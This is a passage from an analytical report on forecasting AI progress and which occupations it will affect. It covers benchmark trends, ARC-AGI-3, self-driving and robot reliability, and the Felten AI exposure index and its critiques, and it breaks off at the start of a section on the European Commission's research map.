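Differences in the models' ages explain part of this correlation. A model from 2026 beats a model from 2023 at nearly everything, so scores on any two benchmarks will be correlated across models of different ages, much as shoe size and reading ability are correlated among schoolchildren. This would happen even if companies had improved each skill by separate means. The benchmarks also lean towards mathematics and reasoning, so a factor common to them may not extend to teaching or sales.

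A single factor also doesn't imply that all benchmarks improve at the same speed. Each benchmark has its own slope, so one number could predict two benchmarks perfectly while one of them rose twice as fast as the other. A forecaster who believed in one factor would extend the overall trend and use each benchmark's curve to predict its score. This would require knowing how hard each kind of task is, but not tracking a separate trend for each.

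The timing of the speed-up is the best evidence for specialised training. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checked how well each predicted later data. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, best described progress on the overall index, METR's time horizons and a separately built mathematics index. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as the others.

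Progress on WeirdML, the fourth measure, had not accelerated. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working machine-learning code without external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused on that kind of setup in training. If general capability had begun improving twice as fast, WeirdML scores should have sped up somewhat too. However, the data covered only about a year before reasoning models, so a modest change could have gone unnoticed.

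More recent results are also uneven. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks from 11 professional and technical fields. GPT-6.2 Astra performed best overall but badly at software engineering, a pattern that a general factor alone cannot explain.

At 14 points a year, the frontier gains 28 points in two years, several times the 6-point gap between Astra's mathematics and software scores. In the fields the benchmarks cover, general progress therefore seems to be the main influence on capabilities over a few years, while specialisation decides which company leads and may shift when a field reaches a given level by some months. This comparison cannot rule out lasting differences in how fast fields improve, because the scaling of the domain scores removes those differences.

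### A fast rise on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions. Players must learn by trial and error what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games, but frontier models scored under 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026, according to its paper *ARC-AGI-3*.

By early September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 and needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3% in November, according to ARC Prize, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

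Those scores come from the standard setup, in which a model carries forward only the notes it saves. A setup adapted to OpenAI's models preserves their internal reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Astra scored 99.9% with this setup, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with it. OpenAI had already found in July that changing these two settings tripled the score of the older GPT-5.6 Sol (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). With the new settings, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had passed the first.

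So changing only the software around a model can raise its score by 30 points or more. An employer who gives an AI agent a proper memory of its earlier work may see the same kind of gain, but a forecast based on tests that use minimal software will not account for it.

On the standard setup, ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from 1% to 62.7% in six months, a gain of 5.1 in log-odds, while the overall index rose by only about 7 or 8 points. One common factor could explain both increases only if ARC-AGI-3 has a slope about twice that of FrontierMath in the example above, which is steep but quite possible. The scores are equally consistent with developers having trained their models on this kind of puzzle after the benchmark came out.

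On either account, a forecast made in March would probably have been too slow. A score near zero is weak evidence that a skill is years away. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that the method tends to overestimate the difficulty of new benchmarks, because nearly all their scores are close to zero, where the curve is flat.

### Checkable and open-ended tasks

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability.

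A task is verifiable if someone can check the result reliably, ideally with a program. For example, a program can test code or determine who won a game. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. This is far easier when a computer can check the attempts. Epoch AI notes that the three measures that accelerated are concentrated in programming and mathematics, so progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

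Progress on WeirdML did not accelerate, even though a program can mark it. Automatic checking may make rapid progress possible without guaranteeing it, if developers also have to choose to train for the task.

There is good evidence of a gap in current performance. Mantell and Stewart report that, in tests on Epoch's own office work, the best models did well at coding and data analysis but fell short at designing experiments and interpreting results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that even the index's top two models did not meet the standard expected of an employee.

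It is harder to tell whether the gap is growing, because few researchers have measured open-ended work repeatedly. Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on long knowledge-work assignments. Astra scored about 90 Elo points higher, which corresponds to winning about 63% of direct comparisons. Its analysis was better, but its presentation was worse. METR's ratings of how well models design evaluations also rose over a year. Models are getting better at open-ended work, but there is no annual rate to compare with the 14 points a year.

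### Which occupations would come first

If a common factor drives progress, AI should become able to do easier tasks before harder ones, whatever the subject. Models that now solve research mathematics should also be improving at ordinary correspondence, scheduling and document review. Occupations with many moderately hard computer tasks, such as customer service representatives, bookkeeping clerks and paralegals, would become more exposed next. Senior specialists would follow later because their tasks are harder.

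If specialised training matters more, the order in which occupations are exposed depends on which tasks developers can check and customers will pay for. Software developers, software testers, security analysts and quantitative analysts would be exposed early despite the difficulty of their work, as would accountants for tasks such as reconciling ledgers, where the totals have to agree. Teachers, human resources specialists and managers would be exposed later. Kan and colleagues chose chip design, finance and law for their benchmark and left out government and real estate, because they wanted the fields where frontier models would have the most impact. If developers direct their training in the same way, estate agents and municipal officials will be exposed later than the difficulty of their work would suggest.

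Under both accounts, software developers are exposed early. The accounts differ most on work that is easy for a competent person but hard to grade, such as answering a customer's complaint. A program can check whether the refund was correct, but the company has to ask customers whether they were satisfied, or wait to see if they come back.

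## Driving and robots: progress in physical work

Epoch AI's index and nearly all of METR's time horizons measure work that people do at a computer. Drivers, warehouse staff, builders, cleaners and care workers spend most of the day on physical work. AI is clearly further behind at this work, but it is harder to say whether it is also improving more slowly. The best evidence for slower improvement comes from a single product, Tesla's driving system.

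### Tesla's 20-month doubling time

Tesla's Full Self-Driving steers and brakes while the owner watches the road and takes over when necessary. The website Tesla FSD Tracker collects reports of these takeovers, known as disengagements, from surveys and two apps. METR used the site's figures for the average distance between disengagements. METR left out software versions with few recorded miles, weighted city and highway driving equally, and converted distance to time by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways.

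Suppose a version averages 400 miles between disengagements. The 200 city miles take 6 hours 40 minutes and the 200 highway miles take 3 hours 20 minutes, so the car drives for 10 hours between takeovers. Like Ord's curve, METR's calculation assumes a constant risk per minute, so the 50% time horizon is

$$T_{50} = \ln 2 \times \text{average time between disengagements}$$

or 6.9 hours in this case. On this measure Tesla's system improved by about 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months, compared with one every two to six months for coding and mathematics.

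A seven-hour horizon would have been excellent for a coding model in 2025, but a driverless taxi needs a far longer one. A car with a seven-hour horizon would need a human on one 15-minute trip in 40. Cutting that to one trip in 10,000 takes eight doublings of the horizon, or about 13 years at Tesla's rate of improvement.

Tesla owners may use the self-driving system only where they expect it to work well, which would make it look more reliable than it is. If they have tried it in harder conditions as the software improved, it has improved faster than METR estimated. METR was more concerned about the lack of data from Waymo, which was probably far ahead of Tesla but did not publish what was needed to compare them. Waymo has claimed thousands of miles between interventions since 2017, but METR found this figure hard to interpret.

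### How Waymo runs a service anyway

Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, carries passengers with nobody at the wheel. It gives more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). Waymo reports that over 271 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault, which is 82% below the human rate of 3.77. They were in about 3 crashes that caused serious injury or death, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance.

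The human rate comes from police records for the same kinds of street, weighted towards the areas where Waymo drives most. Waymo also raised this rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people never report. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), reached a similar result from about 50 million miles driven between 2021 and 2024. It found 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. The figures for individual cities are less reliable because Waymo's driverless cars had only 64 police-reportable crashes in total.

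Even when self-driving technology improves slowly, a company can offer a usable service by choosing where its cars drive. Waymo's cars are at Level 4, the industry's term for cars that need no supervision under certain conditions. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars in Waymo's safety data drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

Suppose a car needs help once in a million miles on mapped city streets and once in a thousand miles everywhere else. If a tenth of its driving is off the mapped streets, it needs help about once in 10,000 miles overall. A company can make the car 100 times more reliable by keeping it on the mapped streets, without improving the software. If reliability doubled every 20 months, the same gain would take 11 years.

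A robotaxi company can add territory as its system improves. Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and by November 2026 it operated in 15 cities. It had already reported 82% fewer injury crashes in its analysis of 170 million miles. Since then, it has progressed by driving more at the same level of safety.

Expansion onto freeways went less smoothly. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting November 11 (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Three cars had entered a construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. Waymo said the Highway 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions, but it suspended freeway rides in its other markets too. It had offered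 them in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). The 82% figure could not have reflected these problems because it compares driving on surface streets only.

Taxi and ride-hailing drivers in Waymo's cities are therefore already exposed for much of their work. Drivers in cities Waymo has not mapped are much less exposed, although their O\*NET job description is the same. Long-distance truck drivers depend on freeways, and delivery drivers also have to carry parcels from the van to the door. For any of these drivers, a list of the roads where Waymo plans to operate next would be more useful than a national doubling time.

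### Robots in tests and at work

Robots also do much better under controlled conditions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives a success rate of 89.4% on RLBench, a set of simulated tasks for robot arms, but only 12% on "real household tasks". eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* traces the second figure to BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark built around 1,000 household activities, on which the best team fully completed 12.4% of tasks. But BEHAVIOR-1K is also a simulation, so the 12% is not a success rate in real homes.

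The two scores may even reflect similar skill. A robot that gets each short action right 89.4% of the time has a 12% chance of completing 19 in a row. At 98% per action, that chance would be 68%, so the household score could rise quickly. A robot that corrects its mistakes would do better than these estimates, and one that meets unfamiliar objects would do worse.

Tests on physical robots tend to be small. In *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), a robot succeeded in 92.5% of attempts at short, familiar tasks such as taking a carrot out of a pot, with only ten attempts per task. A robot that fails a quarter of the time would still succeed in all ten attempts about once in every 18 sets. *DAM-VLA* (2026) reports that a robot picked up and placed objects successfully 91.4% of the time in familiar conditions and 82.2% with new objects, backgrounds and distractions. The failure rate roughly doubled,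 which is a better result than many robots achieve but would be a serious problem for a paying customer.

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) looks for the best robot of any shape for each task in a range and grades how close that robot is to commercial use.

| Task | Reliability | Speed | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking and moving varied warehouse items | over 99% | near human or faster | production deployment |
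| Sorting packages on a conveyor belt | about 95% in a one-hour demonstration | 4 times slower than a person | validated in lab |
| Inserting small objects precisely | 83% for threading shoelaces | 3 to 5 times slower | significant limits in lab |
| Connecting cables inside a PC case | no full attempt | unknown | significant limits in lab |
| Assembling IKEA furniture | no full attempt | unknown | early research |

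Only the first row describes sustained commercial work, and its reliability figure comes from interviews with roboticists. Amazon's Vulcan arm handles items as different as books and bags of sweets, but it works in an area closed to people and requests help when it cannot handle an item. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers after an employee moves the robot into place. Amazon has more than a million robots in its buildings, but most have limited autonomy.

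Folding laundry and tidying are the household tasks closest to commercial use. Physical Intelligence has shown that its models can do both tasks in unfamiliar homes and with unfamiliar objects. Rivière and Denain found essentially no tests of whether robots can do the same for cooking, kitchen cleaning, watering plants or taking out the rubbish. The Robot Report (2026) noted in January that robot makers had struggled to get anything except vacuum cleaners into people's homes.

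Rivière and Denain consider speed a lesser obstacle because a robot can work 20 hours a day. This is somewhat doubtful for paid work. By their own figures, robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, so 20 hours of robot time replace only two to seven hours of human work. To match an eight-hour shift, a robot can be at most 2.5 times slower than a person. Speed matters less in a home, where the robot can fold laundry while everyone is out.

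### Whether robots will catch up

Language models learned from text that people had already written, but robot developers have to collect most of their data by operating robots. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) contrasts the 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, used for Meta's Llama model with about one million recorded episodes in Open X-Embodiment, a shared robot dataset. Robot training data is scarce, although tokens and episodes are hardly comparable units.

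The shortage of robot training data is easing. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model trained on more than 100,000 hours of real robot movements, about 12 times as much as a million half-minute episodes, which would total about 8,300 hours. The model scored 57.4% on RoboCasa365, a benchmark of simulated kitchen tasks, 10.8 points above the previous best. The extra data probably helped, but the model still failed more than four attempts in ten.

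The main reason to expect faster progress is that robot developers now use foundation models, which learn from broad data before being adapted to particular tasks. According to Rivière and Denain, the Toyota Research Institute compared a foundation model with models trained for single tasks, in 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated attempts, and the foundation model did at least as well on nearly every task. In *Beyond Data Scaling*, extra pretraining raised success on the short tasks from 77.5% to 92.5%. But developers still have to fine-tune these models for the harder tasks, so a household robot may need retraining if its owners buy a different dishwasher.

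Simulation lets developers train robots without a fleet of real machines. SkildAI pretrains its models in simulation at very large scale and across many robot bodies. Its robot put earphones into their charging case and corrected misaligned ones, but the company did not show it handling other objects or working in other places. So far, this is weak evidence that simulation solves the problem of transfer.

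Better language models have not helped robots much either. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) explains that robotics companies mostly scale up their own models on their own data. They use small language-and-vision models to interpret commands, and those are already good enough for that. If developers find a way to use frontier models for more of the work, robots could improve much faster than their record suggests. None of the manipulation results above shows such a jump yet.

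Robotics can improve suddenly. Understanding AI (2026) reports that a robot at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, while the fastest robot a year earlier took more than 20 seconds. But the race did not test whether robots can handle unfamiliar objects. Karol Hausman, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told the publication that people, himself included, "are not very good at judging progress in robotics".

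The disagreement is mainly about how fast failure rates will fall. Reliability matters more in physical work than in office work because a robot can't undo dropping a plate the way an office worker can delete a bad draft. Going from 95% reliability, as on the conveyor belt, to the 99.9% that some warehouse robots may achieve means 50 times fewer failures. If failures halve every 20 months, as Tesla's disengagements per hour of driving did, that would take more than nine years. If they halve every six months, it would take less than three. No published data series on robot manipulation is long and consistent enough to show which rate is closer.

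Hardware will slow adoption even if the software improves quickly, because factories have to build each robot (Denain and Rivière, 2026, *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*). Stretch costs an estimated $300,000 to $500,000. Spread over five years of 20-hour days, that is $8 to $14 an hour before maintenance, which is cheap for a robot that unloads boxes faster than a person. At the same price, a robot four times slower than a person would cost $33 to $55 for each hour of human work it replaced, so slow robots have to be much cheaper.

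### Which manual jobs come first

Pickers, stowers and container unloaders in large warehouses are already exposed, because their employers can arrange the building around the robot. The Robot Report says Amazon's Blue Jay, introduced in 2025, can pick, stow and consolidate 75% of the company's items. People would still have to handle the rest, and small warehouses with changing layouts have less to gain. Package sorters will probably be exposed next, once robots get faster.

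Cleaners in hotels and offices are likely to become exposed before cleaners in private homes. A hotel has hundreds of nearly identical rooms, so a robot that needs training for each layout could still be worth buying. A domestic cleaner may work in ten different homes a week, and a robot's skills would have to transfer to each one.

Construction has specialised robots for demolition, bricklaying and surveying, but a building site changes every day. Electricians look safer for now than bricklayers because they work with flexible cables in cramped spaces. This work is similar to the PC task, which no robot has attempted in full.

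The evidence is weakest for care workers. Robots may soon take over some of the laundry and tidying they do, but none of the 11 industrial and household tasks that Rivière and Denain assessed involves touching a person. Their grades therefore don't indicate when a robot could safely help someone out of bed.

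## Benchmark progress matched to human abilities: the Felten index and its successors

The trends described so far come from tests of coding, mathematics, screen work, driving and handling objects, and few occupations closely resemble any of those tests. Edward Felten, a computer scientist, and the management scholars Manav Raj and Robert Seamans score nearly all occupations by treating each as a mixture of the 52 abilities in O\*NET, estimating how strongly advances in AI relate to each ability, and combining the results. They have published several versions of this index since 2018, and the best-known one does not measure change over time.

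### From measured progress to survey ratings

Felten, Raj and Seamans (2017) presented a draft of their method in *Linking Advances in Artificial Intelligence to Skills, Occupations, and Industries*. They started from test results that the Electronic Frontier Foundation was collecting in 16 categories of AI. For each category, they calculated how fast error rates fell on a logarithmic scale. They linked the categories to abilities using a matrix they had drawn up with several computer science PhD students. Then they weighted each ability by its importance and level in each occupation and added up the results.

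Real-time video games had the steepest slope, at 0.271, ahead of image recognition at 0.230. Language modelling, the prediction or imitation of human language, had a slope of only 0.013. Seven categories, including conversation and writing computer programs, got a slope of zero because the foundation had little or no data on their past progress. Airline pilots ranked as the most affected occupation and telemarketers as the second least affected. Extending those slopes into the 2020s would not have predicted chatbots or coding models.

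The published paper, *A Method to Link Advances in Artificial Intelligence to Occupational Abilities* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2018), covered progress from 2010 to 2015. Like the draft, it checked the scores against the Bureau of Labor Statistics' planned updates to its occupational descriptions, on the theory that AI would have changed the most affected jobs. The bureau planned to update three of the ten most affected occupations and none of the ten least affected. Across all occupations, however, the correlation was only 0.07, so the scores explained about half a percent of the variation in which descriptions the bureau planned to update.

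The 2021 version dropped the slopes. Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021), in *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence*, chose ten applications of AI, including image recognition, translation, speech recognition and strategy games. They then surveyed gig workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, about 2,000 of them according to Eckhardt and Goldschlag, in *AI and Jobs*, about how each application relates to each ability. The answers gave a relatedness score $x_{ij}$ between 0 and 1 for application $i$ and ability $j$. The exposure of an ability is the sum

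$$A_j = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \alpha_i x_{ij}$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the weight of each application, which the 2021 version sets to 1 for all ten. The exposure of occupation $k$ is then

$$\text{AIOE}_k = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{52} A_j L_{jk} I_{jk}}{\sum_{j=1}^{52} L_{jk} I_{jk}}$$

Here $L_{jk}$ is the level of ability $j$ that the occupation requires and $I_{jk}$ is the ability's importance, each divided by the maximum of its O\*NET scale. AIOE stands for AI Occupational Exposure. Finally, Felten and colleagues rescale the scores so that the average occupation scores 0 and the standard deviation is 1.

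The denominator, new in 2021, is the sum of the weights, so dividing by it turns each occupation's total into an average. Surgeons need a wide range of mental, physical and sensory abilities, so their total is the third highest, just above that of physicists. After the division, physicists rank 61st out of 774 occupations and surgeons 387th. The 2017 ranking used totals, which probably helped put pilots and surgeons near the top and makes it hard to compare with later rankings.

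The index uses the level of ability an occupation requires as a weight rather than a threshold. Lawyers need a higher level of speaking ability than paralegals do, so speaking counts for more in their score, but the index cannot represent an AI system that speaks well enough only for the paralegal's work.

The scores in the 2018 paper and its draft contain a time trend because they depend on how fast AI improved. The measure that *Artificial Intelligence and Employment* (Georgieff and Hyee, 2022) extended to 23 OECD countries also contains one, because it is higher for occupations that rely on abilities where AI has made the most progress. The 2021 index has no time trend. Felten and colleagues call it forward-looking, but its scores will not change unless O\*NET revises its occupations or someone repeats the survey.

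Growth rates could re-enter the index through the weights $\alpha_i$. *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2023) introduced these weights to isolate one application, setting the weight to 1 for language modelling and 0 for the rest. This is an extreme growth scenario in which only language models improve. With these weights, telemarketers ranked first for exposure, having been close to the bottom in 2017.

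### How growth rates can change a ranking

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose work draws on only three abilities: written comprehension, number facility (O\*NET's name for quick and correct arithmetic) and finger dexterity. Each entry in the first two rows is an ability's importance multiplied by its level. The other rows give AI's exposure score for each ability this year and two possible gains by next year.

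| | Written comprehension | Number facility | Finger dexterity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paralegals | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 |
| Bookkeeping clerks | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 |
| Exposure this year | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Even growth | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.02 |
| Uneven growth | +0.05 | +0.20 | +0.02 |

The weights add up to 1 for both occupations, so dividing by their total doesn't change the scores. Paralegals score 0.72 × 0.60 + 0.12 × 0.50 + 0.16 × 0.10, or 0.51. The same calculation gives the clerks 0.47.

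| | Paralegals | Bookkeeping clerks |
|---|---|---|
| This year | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Next year, even growth | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Next year, uneven growth | 0.57 | 0.59 |

If AI improves equally at reading and arithmetic, both occupations' exposure rises by the same amount and paralegals stay ahead. If it improves four times as much at arithmetic, the clerks overtake them within a year. Ranking the two jobs for next year therefore requires separate growth rates for the abilities that distinguish them.

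The actual index would account for growth one step earlier, in the ten applications, and then use the survey matrix to translate it to the abilities. The ten applications do not include mathematics or programming, so the index has no weight to adjust for these two fields, which have shown some of the fastest measured progress since 2021.

### Benchmarks in place of the ten applications

Gulati (2025), in *Benchmarking the Future of Work*, proposed a remedy, the Benchmark-based AI Occupational Exposure measure, or BAIOE. It connects the trajectories of benchmarks in language, reasoning, vision and mixed media to the same 52 abilities, using O\*NET's task descriptions as a bridge, and turns the results into a score for each occupation. The aim is to forecast where pressure to automate will appear. In its simplest form, a measure of this kind replaces the fixed weights with scores that change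 over time:

$$A_j(t) = \sum_b x_{bj} S_b(t)$$

where $S_b(t)$ is the best score on benchmark $b$ at time $t$ and $x_{bj}$ is how closely that benchmark relates to ability $j$. A forecaster extends each $S_b$ into the future, recalculates the abilities and then the occupations, as in the example above.

This restores the time trend but introduces the problem of saturation. If the reading benchmarks were nearly saturated and the arithmetic ones were new, the forecast could move bookkeeping clerks above paralegals even if models had improved just as much at reading. Abilities without benchmarks also appear to make no progress, as conversation did in 2017. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, compared 43 AI agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with human employment to examine how well they represent the labour market.

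*Becoming The Man Without Qualities?* (2026) ranks occupations by AI benchmark scores. Cantarella, Molinari and Strozzi, who published the study through IZA, a network of labour economists, collected 383 benchmarks and, for each year from 2023 to 2025, averaged the AI companies' best scores on each one. They then used a small language model to compare each benchmark's description with O\*NET's definitions of capabilities (abilities, skills and fields of knowledge). A capability's exposure is the average score on the benchmarks whose descriptions resemble its definition. An occupation's exposure depends on how important each capability is to it.

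The top five occupations differ sharply between versions of the method:

| Rank | Measured progress (2017) | Ten applications, equal weights (2021) | Language modelling only (2023) | Benchmark scores (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Airline pilots | Genetic counsellors | Telemarketers | Mathematicians |
| 2 | Physicists | Financial examiners | English lecturers | Statisticians |
| 3 | Surgeons | Actuaries | Foreign language lecturers | Mathematics lecturers |
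| 4 | Commercial pilots | Purchasing agents | History lecturers | Biostatisticians |
| 5 | Air traffic controllers | Budget analysts | Law lecturers | Actuaries |

The bottom of the list varies less between versions. Textile pressers, slaughterers or cafeteria attendants are near the bottom in most of them, and dancers are last in the 2021 index.

Mathematicians lead the 2026 ranking partly because the text matching linked mathematics contests to O\*NET's definition of deductive reasoning. Deductive reasoning was by far the most exposed capability, at 0.69 compared with 0.43 for oral comprehension. Chemistry scored 0.002, about the same as muscular strength. Models answer difficult chemistry questions well, so the low score must come from the matching or from chemistry's low importance in most jobs.

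### Whether job requirements have changed

All of these forecasts hold an occupation's mix of abilities fixed while AI improves. That is reasonable for a few years. In 2021, Felten and colleagues found that their scores changed little in the short to medium term when O\*NET revised its descriptions. But if AI takes over part of a job, the job may come to require different abilities.

Cantarella and colleagues looked for such changes between 2011 and 2025. For each capability in each occupation, they multiplied the required level by its importance and compared the results for the two years. Within an occupation, requirements rose more for more exposed capabilities, with a difference of 0.25 on the exposure scale associated with a rise of 0.5 percentage points. But across 372 occupations, after controlling for industry, education and other characteristics, those with 0.25 more exposure had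 a decline of about 3.5 points in their overall requirements. Cantarella and colleagues interpret this as specialisation, in which exposed jobs demand more of a few capabilities and fewer capabilities overall. An accountant, for example, might need stronger analytical skills but less of everything else.

The dates make it hard to attribute these changes to AI. The benchmark scores begin in 2023, so 12 of the 14 years of change came before them. O\*NET also updates occupations irregularly, and the study excluded only those with no update since 2013. An occupation last updated in 2016 could stay in the sample with ratings that predate ChatGPT. A second measure in the study, which counts AI publications back to 2011, gave the same pattern, but it doesn't measure whether employers were using the technology.

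The comparison also raises a statistical worry, because importance is both a weight on exposure and part of the change in requirements. Cantarella and colleagues argue that this overlap alone cannot create a correlation in a fixed direction. But when they removed importance from the outcome, the coefficient for the benchmark measure fell from 0.020 to 0.008 and was significant only at the 10% level, while the one for publications fell to nearly zero. They take this to mean that AI mainly affects the capabilities that matter most in a job. It could equally mean that O\*NET's importance ratings shifted for reasons unrelated to AI, and the study does not establish which explanation is right.

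### One factor behind the scores

If job requirements changed along with exposure, the cause might simply be that cognitive work was changing. Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, raises this problem for the Felten index. Across 773 occupations, the 2021 scores correlate at 0.85 with an index of how much an occupation relies on cognitive abilities, and at −0.91 with an index of manual abilities. A single factor accounts for about 88% of the variation across the AI applications behind the Felten index. Rai concludes that the index largely relabels cognitive content as exposure to AI.

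The 2023 paper by Felten and colleagues independently supports this. The language-only scores had a correlation of 0.979 with the original ones, so they preserved about 96% of the variation despite leaving out nine of the ten applications. The Mechanical Turk workers apparently saw most applications, from chess to translation, as related to much the same abilities.

The algebra shows what this does to a forecast. Suppose the applications relate to abilities in exactly the same pattern, differing only in strength, so that $x_{ij} = c_i g_j$. Then

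$$A_j = g_j \sum_i \alpha_i c_i$$

and the growth rates are confined to a sum that is the same for every ability. Faster progress multiplies every occupation's score by the same amount. No choice of growth rates could make the bookkeeping clerks overtake the paralegals, because gains in any application would reach reading and arithmetic in the same proportion. The real matrix comes close enough to this case that unequal growth changes most scores very little.

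The index can therefore rank jobs by exposure but can't show which capability puts a job high on the list. An actuary and a history lecturer both score highly, and their scores give little reason to expect a breakthrough in mathematics to affect the actuary first. This limitation matters little if all cognitive abilities improve together, as one general factor in model performance would imply. But the index isn't evidence that they do, because it would look nearly the same if they improved at very different speeds.

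In 2023 Felten and colleagues found that better-paid occupations are more exposed to language models, but Rai finds that among equally cognitive jobs, the more exposed ones tend to pay less. A widely used set of task ratings by GPT-4 has a correlation of 0.86 with the Felten index. The ratings come from a separate method, but they also have a correlation of 0.70 with cognitive content, so much of the agreement may come from both measures distinguishing desk work from manual work.

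### What defenders can reply

Felten and colleagues wrote in 2021 that cognitive abilities were the main driver of the scores. They attributed this to AI itself, which is mostly software and so has little effect on physical work. Language models have since advanced much further than household robots, which supports their view, and their index was broadly right to rank budget analysts above roofers. But the ranking is weak evidence for the index, because a simple measure of cognitive content, built without any data on AI, would have produced nearly the same order.

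The 2021 paper also includes two equally cognitive jobs that the index scores differently. Cognitive abilities make up 80% of the requirements for both accountants and mathematical technicians, but accountants are at the 99th percentile of exposure and mathematical technicians at the 68th. The difference lies in the remaining 20%, which is mostly sensory for accountants and about half physical for the technicians. By these figures, physical and movement abilities make up about 2% of an accountant's requirements and 9% of a technician's. So the index reflects more than cognition, but the additional factor here is manual content, which Rai's second correlation already covers.

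Robustness checks provide limited support for the index. Felten and colleagues found similar results when they left out some applications or used only survey respondents with graduate or technical degrees, which makes errors in the survey less of a concern. But removing applications would also barely change the scores if all the applications carried the same information. The scores are higher for occupations whose job advertisements mention AI skills, though employers may seek those skills mainly in cognitive jobs anyway.

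Although the original and language-only scores have a correlation of 0.979, only four occupations are in the top 20 of both lists: judges, history lecturers, arbitrators and clinical psychologists. University teachers replace the financial and numerical jobs. With hundreds of occupations, a small change in scores can reorder those that are close together. This change makes sense, because lecturers in the humanities work mainly with language. It is still unclear how much of the 4% of variance that the two sets of scores don't share is information about AI and how much is noise in the survey.

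Defenders of the index can also attribute the problem to the survey rather than the formula. In the 2017 draft, which used the researchers' own matrix, Felten and colleagues simulated an advance in one category at a time. Better speech recognition affected physicists most and put speech-language pathologists in the top ten, while better video-game play affected airline pilots most and brought in firefighters and mobile home installers. Only airline pilots, surgeons and air traffic controllers were in the top ten for all three categories they tried. The researchers described their matrix as rudimentary, but with it, different kinds of progress produced different rankings.

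*Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2022) uses the Felten index alongside two other measures that rest on different assumptions. One of them, by Michael Webb, compares the text of AI patents with job descriptions. Rai finds that Webb's measure has almost no correlation with the Felten index (0.03) and only a weak one with the cognitive content of jobs (0.13), so an exposure score doesn't have to track how cognitive a job is. But Rai did not test whether Webb's measure captures exposure either, and its correlation with cognitive content could be weak because the measure is inaccurate.

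The most direct fix would be to test models on each ability or skill instead of using survey ratings. *The AI Skills Shift* (Jadhav and Danve, 2026) tried this with four older models and 263 text tasks covering all 35 O\*NET skills. The models scored highest on mathematics, at 73 out of 100, and second lowest on reading comprehension, at 46. But the automatic scoring rewarded longer and more structured answers, so the models averaged 61 on hard tasks and 53 on easy ones. They may have scored badly on reading because a good answer to a reading question is often short.

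## The European Commission's map from AI research to occupations

An exposure score that follows AI's progress needs a way to compare benchmarks from different fields. Speech recognisers are measured by error rate and Go programs by win rate, and a breakthrough can change either suddenly. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, counts how much people write about each benchmark instead of comparing results. It published its map from AI research to occupations in 2021 and revised it in March 2026.

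### Three layers and their judges

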